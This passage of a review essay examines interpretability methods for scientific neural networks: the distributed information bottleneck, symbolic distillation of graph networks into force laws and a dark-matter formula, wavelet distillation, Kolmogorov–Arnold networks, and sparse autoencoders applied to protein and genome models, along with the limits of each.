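An allocation describes what enters the network that makes the prediction, but not what happens inside it. For example, the distributed bottleneck gives identical allocations and matrices for the AND and OR rules from the start of this section. Exchanging the labels 0 and 1 turns one rule into the other, so both have the same entropy and the same mutual information in every column. In the example of the two disease genes, the bottleneck would show that each gene is informative alone, but not whether blocking one of them is enough. The simple interaction score described earlier does show this, using four evaluations of the network.

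Murphy and Bassett acknowledge that the method cannot show how changing an input from one value to another changes the output, and they warn that its matrices are easy to over-interpret. They recommend using it alongside other methods, for instance to choose a smaller set of features for a model whose effects are readable. This seems the right way to use it, because cutting a hundred measurements to eight leaves only 28 pairs to test instead of 4,950.

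The method also doesn't solve the problem of suppressor variables, which receive bits because they are worth paying for whenever they improve the prediction.

### The choice of features

A relationship can look simple or complicated depending on how the scientist divides the input into features. One black-and-white picture in the 2022 preprint had a slanted boundary between its two halves. One bit about which side of the boundary a point was on would determine its colour, but the network received horizontal and vertical positions, and a slanted line can't be described with only a little information from those. As the penalty on information increased, the boundary blurred into a horizontal gradient.

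Murphy and Bassett showed the same effect with the *Mona Lisa*, by training networks to predict the colour at each position in the painting. The coarse versions consisted of rectangular blocks when the networks used horizontal and vertical coordinates, and of diamond shapes when positions were measured along six different axes. Since the painting was the same, the shapes reflect the coordinates. Murphy and Bassett conclude that choosing features takes expertise and careful analysis. For the glass, physicists already had a description in rings that worked well. In a new field, the first description may be a poor one, and researchers will not be able to tell from a long, complicated series of models whether the complexity comes from the system or the description.

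### Redundant features and the best allocation

In the experiment with six axes, any two would have been enough to locate a point. The network eventually relied on two and dropped the rest, and Murphy and Bassett conclude that redundancy is not a significant challenge for the method. That is true for prediction, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know which features matter.

Suppose that X1 and X2 are coins that always land the same way, and the outcome matches them. One full bit from either coin predicts the outcome perfectly. Taking half a bit from each incurs the same penalty but gives only about 0.71 bits about the outcome if each message is a noisy copy of its coin, because the two messages partly repeat each other. The loss is therefore lower when all the information comes from one coin. The random starting weights determine which coin that is, and the other appears irrelevant.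 Caraker and colleagues' theorem on unstable rankings also applies here, since two runs can rank the two features in opposite orders.

In the glass, densities in neighbouring rings probably carry some of the same information, and each published allocation comes from a single run. Repeating the run with several seeds, as Caraker's group did for SHAP values, would show which parts of the allocation are stable. Each run would take a few hours.

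Even without redundant features, the series may not contain the best possible models. Training uses substitutes for the true information, so an optimal result is not guaranteed, according to the 2022 preprint. Interactions like XOR add another problem. Half a bit from each of two coins gives the network at most 0.29 bits about their XOR, while a full bit from each gives 1 bit. Taking half a bit from each is therefore never the best choice. When β, the penalty per bit, is below ½, it is better to take both bits in full, and when β is above ½, it is better to take nothing. The partial models that the method records for XOR must be stages that the network passes through as β rises, not optimal solutions for a particular β. In the 2024 tests, these stages were still close to the best of 2,500 randomly generated compression schemes, so the problem may be minor in practice.

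A more basic ambiguity arises when the data cover only some of the possible input combinations. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) argues that a dataset can uniquely determine how information is distributed among a system's inputs only if it fully specifies how the outputs depend on them. The logic circuit data met this condition because they included all 1,024 input combinations. The glass data did not, and almost no other scientific dataset does.

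### Later uses

Few researchers have adopted the distributed form. By early 2026, *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (2024) had 10 citations in Scopus, and most of the follow-up work comes from Murphy and co-workers. In *Surveying the space of descriptions of a composite system with machine learning*, Murphy and Zhang (2024) also give each component of a system its own channel, but use the channels to study how the components relate to one another. *Which bits went where?* (2024) applies distributed bottlenecks to pairs of time series to find which parts of one series' past help predict the other's future. A review, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), describes an application to a chaotic double pendulum, where the method measured how much each angle and velocity contributes to a forecast as the forecast extends further ahead.

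Other groups have recently used the ordinary bottleneck on biological data. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) compresses DNA sequences into a few numbers that predict how active a gene is. For a simple type of gene regulation, using more than two numbers added no predictive information, which matched the two proteins that control the gene. Dubnov, Piran and colleagues developed bioIB, a method for measurements of thousands of genes in single cells. It extracts the part of the data most relevant to a chosen signal, such as the progression of a disease, according to ELSC's *Paper of the month* (2026). Both studies show that biologists find compression useful, but neither tests limiting the information from each feature separately. No independent group has yet used the distributed form to make a prediction about a natural system and confirm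 it by experiment, as the knot and DNA researchers did with attribution.

The most recent extension moves the bottlenecks inside the network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes each one separately, except in components called attention heads, where the patches exchange information. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, placed a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads in a small transformer and trained it to sort photographs into 100 classes. With no exchange between patches, accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified transformer. Allowing an average of about 0.14 bits per patch, as measured by the training penalty, raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and allowing about 1.4 bits per patch raised it by roughly 2 more. Even with the penalty set to zero, the bottlenecks lowered accuracy by up to about a percentage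 point.

When the penalty on transmitting information is high, only a few heads transmit any, so there are fewer to study. Murphy prefers training with this penalty to adding bottlenecks to a finished network, because the finished network would then have to work under conditions that were absent from its training. Ablation has the same weakness when it creates inputs that never occur.

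## Turning trained networks into equations or named internal features

The distributed information bottleneck shows how much information a network takes from each feature, but not what the network computes from it. Two other approaches are meant to describe the computation. Symbolic distillation fits a short formula to a trained network or to one part of it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's internal activity as a few active entries from a long list, and people can then try to name those entries.

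### Forces inside a graph network

Symbolic regression is a computer search for formulas directly in data. The program typically starts with random formulas, alters and combines them, and keeps those that are short and accurate. But the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the search becomes impractical for data such as the positions and masses of many particles at once. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, avoided this problem by training a network first and then searching for formulas that describe its parts.

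They used a graph network, which suits systems of interacting objects. It predicts a particle's acceleration in three steps:

1. One network takes the properties of the particle and of one neighbour, and produces a list of numbers called a message.
2. The model adds up the messages from all the neighbours.
3. A second network takes this sum and the particle's own properties, and predicts the acceleration.

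The formula search can then handle each network separately. If each of the two networks has a billion candidate formulas, the search considers two billion formulas instead of a billion billion combinations. When Cranmer's group ran the search on the raw simulation data, they found only meaningless formulas that fitted badly.

Nobody tells the network what a force is, but a short argument shows why the messages can turn into forces. Ignoring mass, let φ be the second network, e1 and e2 the messages from two neighbours, and F1 and F2 the forces they exert. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, then

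φ(e1) = F1, φ(e2) = F2 and φ(e1 + e2) = F1 + F2

so φ of a sum is the sum of the φs, which makes φ linear. If a message has as many numbers as the force has components, φ is normally reversible, and each message must be the true force, perhaps rotated or stretched. If a message has 100 numbers, many different messages give the same force, and nothing pushes the network towards a readable one.

The group tested this on simulations of four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. For each type of message, the table shows how well the true forces accounted for the message's main components (1 is perfect) and in how many of the eight cases the formula search recovered the law.

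| Message | Match to true forces | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, unrestricted | 0.00–0.04 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 numbers | 0.95–1.00 | 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on their size | 0.00–1.00 | 6 |
| 100 noisy numbers, penalty on information | 0.19–0.88 | 4 |

The unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as those whose messages were limited to two or three numbers, so you could not tell from their accuracy that their messages were unreadable. The penalty in the last row is the same as in the distributed information bottleneck, but with one fixed weight, and it made the predictions much worse.

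The search produces a series of increasingly complex formulas, such as these for a two-dimensional force that weakens in proportion to distance. Here m2 is the neighbour's mass, r is its distance, and Δx and Δy are its displacement in each direction.

| Complexity | Formula for one number in the message | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8.71·Δx / r | 68.3 |
| 8 | −34.8·Δx / r² | 31.2 |
| 10 | −15.6·m2·Δx / r² | 7.9 |
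| 14 | (10.7·Δy − 15.5·m2·Δx) / r² | 2.5 |
| 16 | (4.59·m2·Δy − 15.5·m2·Δx) / r² | 0.47 |
| 18 | The same, minus 0.238 | 0.42 |

Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest relative drop in error per unit of added complexity. Here that is the fifth formula, which has the correct form. The whole list is close to the series of approximations that Murphy and Bassett ask for. Each formula also shows the direction of the effect and how the quantities combine, which an allocation of bits does not.

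### A new formula for dark matter

The group then tried a problem with no known formula. A simulation of the universe contained 215,854 halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter is around each halo, using the positions, speeds and masses of the halos nearby. The network could send 100 numbers per message, but after training with a penalty on their size, only one of them varied noticeably. The search gave

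excess density = C1 + e / (C2 + C3·M)

e = sum over neighbours of (C4 + Mj) / (C5 + (C6·rj)^C7)

where M is the halo's own mass, Mj and rj are the mass and distance of neighbour j, and the Cs are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, which adds up the masses within 20 units of distance.

Cranmer and colleagues say the formula makes physical sense because closer halos count for more, but they find its other differences from the handmade formula less clear. The fitted constants suggest a simpler reading, that the new formula also adds up mass within a nearly fixed distance but fits that distance to the data. C7 is about 20, so a neighbour's contribution hardly changes with distance up to a certain radius and then drops sharply, from about 90% of its maximum at 10% below that radius to about 13% at 10% above it. Some of the improvement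 may come from fitting the radius, especially because the target is itself a density smoothed over a region.

To test the formula on unfamiliar cases, the group repeated the procedure without the 20% of halos with the densest surroundings. The search found a formula of the same form. On the training halos, the average error was 0.063 for the network and 0.081 for the formula. On the excluded halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's to 0.089.

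### Rediscovering gravity

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates them with a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they were much cleaner than raw telescope records.

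The network did not receive the masses, but had one adjustable number per body that could play this role. It predicted accelerations with a relative error of around 0.2%, although its simulated orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. The search then tested over a hundred million formulas, and the best one had the form of Newton's law:

force = −G · M1 · M2 / r², along the line between the bodies

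Orbits calculated with this formula were more accurate than the network's. The masses the network had learned were off by 9.1% on average. When the group put the formula in place of the network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, so the data contain little information about their masses.

Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into the network, made its predictions independent of the system's position in space, and rotated the data at random so that no direction was special. They also used spherical coordinates and logarithms, which suit a force that depends on distance. They acknowledge that the discovery depended on these choices and argue that no method can find a theory without some assumptions.

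A network without such a structure can predict orbits well and still contain no single force law. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues in which transformers trained on planetary orbits made accurate predictions, but formula searches on those predictions gave different force laws for different samples.

### Symbolic distillation in 2026

SymTorch is a software package that fits formulas to any chosen part of a network, replaces that part with them, and lets the rest continue training. Tan's group used it to repeat the particle experiments with four force laws and two message components for each. Networks with two-number messages gave the correct form in all eight cases, though sometimes with a term missing.

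A new version did too. It starts with 100 numbers and gradually removes those that vary least. Tan and colleagues say that this version does not require the number of dimensions beforehand. But they describe the removal as stopping when the messages match the dimension of the system, so somebody still has to supply that number.

Another test used the Lorenz system, the same three chaotic equations used to check attribution methods. Tan and colleagues mixed its three variables into ten measurements. A linear layer compressed these back to three numbers, a small network predicted how the three would change, and the search translated the small network into formulas. The formulas had almost twice the network's error on the trajectory used for the data, although both errors were tiny, but they did much better than the network on 200 new trajectories.

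The formulas also reproduced the familiar two-lobed shape, but they are not the Lorenz equations under a linear change of coordinates. Two of the three formulas contain products of three variables, while the Lorenz equations contain products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates cannot alter that. Tan's group accepts that the formulas differ from the true equations and attributes this partly to the network's imperfect approximation of the dynamics. A scientist who did not know the true equations would have three long formulas that predict well, but no easy way to tell which terms describe the real system.

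Which formula to choose from the list also depends on how it will be used. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), the formula that best matched the rates of change had a complexity of 30, but a formula of complexity 23 simulated a whole trajectory better. *Neural Symbollic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modelling* (2026) gives the network a smaller role, using it only to smooth noisy data before a separate regression builds the formula from a library of terms.

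Tan and colleagues describe symbolic distillation as underexplored and limited to fairly small parts of networks. The search for a formula becomes harder with every added variable. An ordinary network may also spread one relationship over many components, so that no single component has a meaningful formula.

### Distilling a network into wavelets

A translation can also use building blocks other than algebraic formulas. A wavelet is a short wave-like pattern. Stretched to several widths and placed at many positions, copies of it can add up to any signal, and the amount of each copy is called a coefficient. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, use a trained network to choose the shape of the wavelet. They minimize

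(error in rebuilding the signal) + (penalty for an invalid or inefficient wavelet) + γ · (total size of the attribution scores)

The scores are the network's gradients with respect to the coefficients, and γ sets their influence. The last term favours wavelets for which the network depends on only a few coefficients. The scores are therefore used to train the wavelet, and the scientist interprets the wavelet instead of the scores.

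In cosmology, the group trained a network to infer the average density of matter from 100,000 simulated maps. They then found peaks in the maps with small filters taken from the learned wavelets, and estimated the density from those peaks. The error was 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for the network and 0.0126 for the best standard filter. The filters resembled ones that cosmologists already used to find peaks, consistent with what Ribli, Pataki and Csabai had learned from their network.

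The cell biology example concerns clathrin, a protein that helps cells take in outside material. The network used the brightness of labelled clathrin over time to predict the signal from a second protein, which appears when uptake succeeds, but it accounted for only 23.7% of the variance. A linear model with 30 wavelet coefficients scored about 10% higher. Its wavelet responded to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, as biologists expected.

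It is less clear how much of this came from the network. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) reports a control without the attribution term. A standard wavelet accounted for 19.7% of the variance, and a wavelet adapted to the clathrin signals alone accounted for 23.1%. More than half of the improvement over the standard wavelet therefore did not need the network. A simulation in which the method recovered a planted wavelet is also weak evidence, because Ha's group chose the settings that brought the result closest to the known answer.

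### Fitting formulas to learned curves

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network already consists of learned curves, one for each connection. After training, a researcher can remove the unimportant connections and match each remaining curve to a familiar function. The original paper, *KAN* (2024), shows a network that learned to divide x by y with two logarithms and an exponential, because

x / y = exp(log x − log y)

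A scientist still has to recognize the identity, but the curves are useful even without formulas. A network can learn the curve of a special function that a formula search cannot find because it is missing from the search's list, and the scientist can then plot that curve.

By 2026, researchers were using these networks on many scientific problems. *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) applies a network with four input features and five hidden units to a problem in quantum physics, which makes 25 curves to read. According to *SW-KAN* (2026), version 2.0 of the design added units that multiply and a tool that converts the network into formulas. With multiplying units, the network doesn't need to express a product through squares or logarithms.

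*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that a network can predict well even if its learned curves have no simple formulas, and therefore includes familiar functions during training instead of fitting them only at the end. *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025) reports that formulas accounted for over 99% of the variation in each active node of its network. However, small errors in one curve pass through the later ones, so accurate individual fits do not guarantee an accurate complete formula.

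### When the translation beats the original

The table compares networks with their translations. In each row, a lower number is better.

| Task | Network | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter, halos used in training | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| Dark matter, halos in denser regions | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Masses in the solar system | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| Matter density from simulated maps | 0.0116 | 0.0103 |
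| Lorenz system, original trajectory | 8.2 | 15.7 |

The translations lost accuracy on familiar data in two cases, but they often predicted better than the network on other data. The better predictions also mean that the translations don't describe the network faithfully. For example, the formula was more accurate on halos in denser regions because it computed something different from the network. Some of the gains also come from refitting constants or masses to the data after the search.

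A scientist interested in dark matter will probably not mind, since the formula can be tested against the data without reference to the network, which was only a means of finding it. Someone who has to explain the network's own predictions cannot ignore the network in this way.

### Whether a short formula is enough

*On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) challenges the common assumption that a short equation is automatically interpretable. Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model derived from such principles. Which principles count as basic depends on the field.

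One of their examples is a formula for how far a beam bends under a force F:

u = a·F − b·F²

An engineer recognizes the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam getting stiffer. But if F is the hours a student spends studying and u is a test score, the same formula can't be interpreted this way. The engineer can interpret the equation because of what they know about beams, not because it is short. Another example is an equation for how a substance spreads through a fluid, in which three terms describe known processes and a fourth is short but unfamiliar. A reader can't tell what the fourth term represents just because it is short.

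Rowan and Doostan's best example is Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The laws were short and accurate, but Kepler could not say why they held. About 70 years later, Newton derived them from his mechanics and the law of gravity. Rowan and Doostan conclude that a truly new principle is never interpretable when first discovered, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. They still value short equations, because a later theory is more likely to lead to a short equation than to a neural network with thousands of weights.

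They are right that a short formula can leave the mechanism unexplained. The discoverers of the dark matter formula, for example, could write it down before they understood all its parts. But the definition seems to leave out something scientists want. Rowan and Doostan say that the energy stored in a deformed material would be interpretable even if an ordinary neural network computed it, because engineers know what stored energy is. Engineers would know what the network's output means, but not how it depends on the deformation.

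The network in the solar system study had Newton's laws of motion built in, so the part that computed forces was an empirical component of a physical model. It was therefore interpretable by the definition before the search began. Yet nobody could have read from its weights that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, which the formula made obvious.

It is therefore better to treat finding a formula and deriving it as separate achievements. A formula can make a relationship readable, including its direction, range and interactions, and a derivation can explain why the relationship holds. This is close to the distinction Gambhir and colleagues draw between interpretability and explainability. Kepler's laws described planetary motion about 70 years before Newton explained them. A network that produced something as good as those laws would be a great success, even if the explanation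 took just as long.

### Naming internal features

Large models of proteins and genomes have far too many parts for a formula search. They also often use the same internal unit for several unrelated things, which makes single units hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these uses. It takes the model's internal activity a, a list of numbers, and converts it into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds the activity from z. In the basic version, training minimizes

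‖a − â‖² + λ · (z1 + z2 + … )

where â is the rebuilt activity, no entry of z is negative, and λ is the price of using the entries. Each entry is an internal feature and has a fixed direction, which the autoencoder adds to â in proportion to the entry's size.

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with entries of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ. If its list also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), it needs only a single entry of 5, and the penalty falls to 5λ. Training therefore favours directions that often occur as a unit, which researchers hope correspond to something meaningful.

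Researchers name an internal feature by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. In biology, they can also compare its activity with databases of known sites and structures. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) did this for ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. Up to 2,548 of the autoencoder's features per layer matched known concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, covering up to 143 concepts. Among the network's original units, at most 46 per layer had a clear match, covering 15 concepts. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder because it has more features that could match, but the difference in the number of concepts is large.

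*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to a model trained on trillions of DNA letters. Some internal features marked the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others marked protein binding sites or DNA left behind by viruses. None of these were labelled during training. This is good evidence that the model had learned real biology, but in both papers the main support for the features' names is that they match existing annotations. A laboratory test of a new internal feature, like the DNA edits that followed BPNet, would be much stronger evidence.

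### Unstable, incomplete and dependent on known concepts

The internal features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders for a language model that differed only in their random seeds. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. Results may differ for biological models, but a scientist should check that an interesting feature appears again with another seed. The same check applies to a ranking of SHAP values.

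The reconstruction is also incomplete. In the example above, the penalty shrinks the best entry from 5 to 5 − λ/2, so some of the activity is missing even though the list contains the perfect direction. Newer versions avoid this shrinkage by limiting the number of active entries instead, but they still lose information. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a team at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction from 16 million internal features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing activity may be important, but no named feature describes it.

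In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

The dependence on existing knowledge may be the most serious limitation for discovery. An internal feature that matches a known binding site is easy to name but adds little to biology. One that matches nothing could be a discovery, a mixture of several known things, or an accident of training, and the database cannot distinguish these. Researchers can ask a language model to suggest a description, but the model also relies on existing concepts. A formula with an unfamiliar term has a similar problem, but researchers can at least calculate what the term does.

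### How the scope differs from feature scores

Both approaches are also post-hoc because they work on a trained network, although the most successful formula searches depended on restrictions during training. For the function 3·x1 + x1·x2 used earlier, attribution gave two scores for one point, while a successful formula search would return the function itself, including the interaction. The formula would describe the model, but not necessarily the natural system.

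A sparse autoencoder describes intermediate quantities that the network computes. It might find an internal feature that becomes active when two DNA motifs occur together, which no score for a single letter could show. But the feature's name only describes when it is active. To learn what the network does with the feature, researchers usually switch it off and measure the change in the output. This is also ablation, and it can miss internal features that replace each other.
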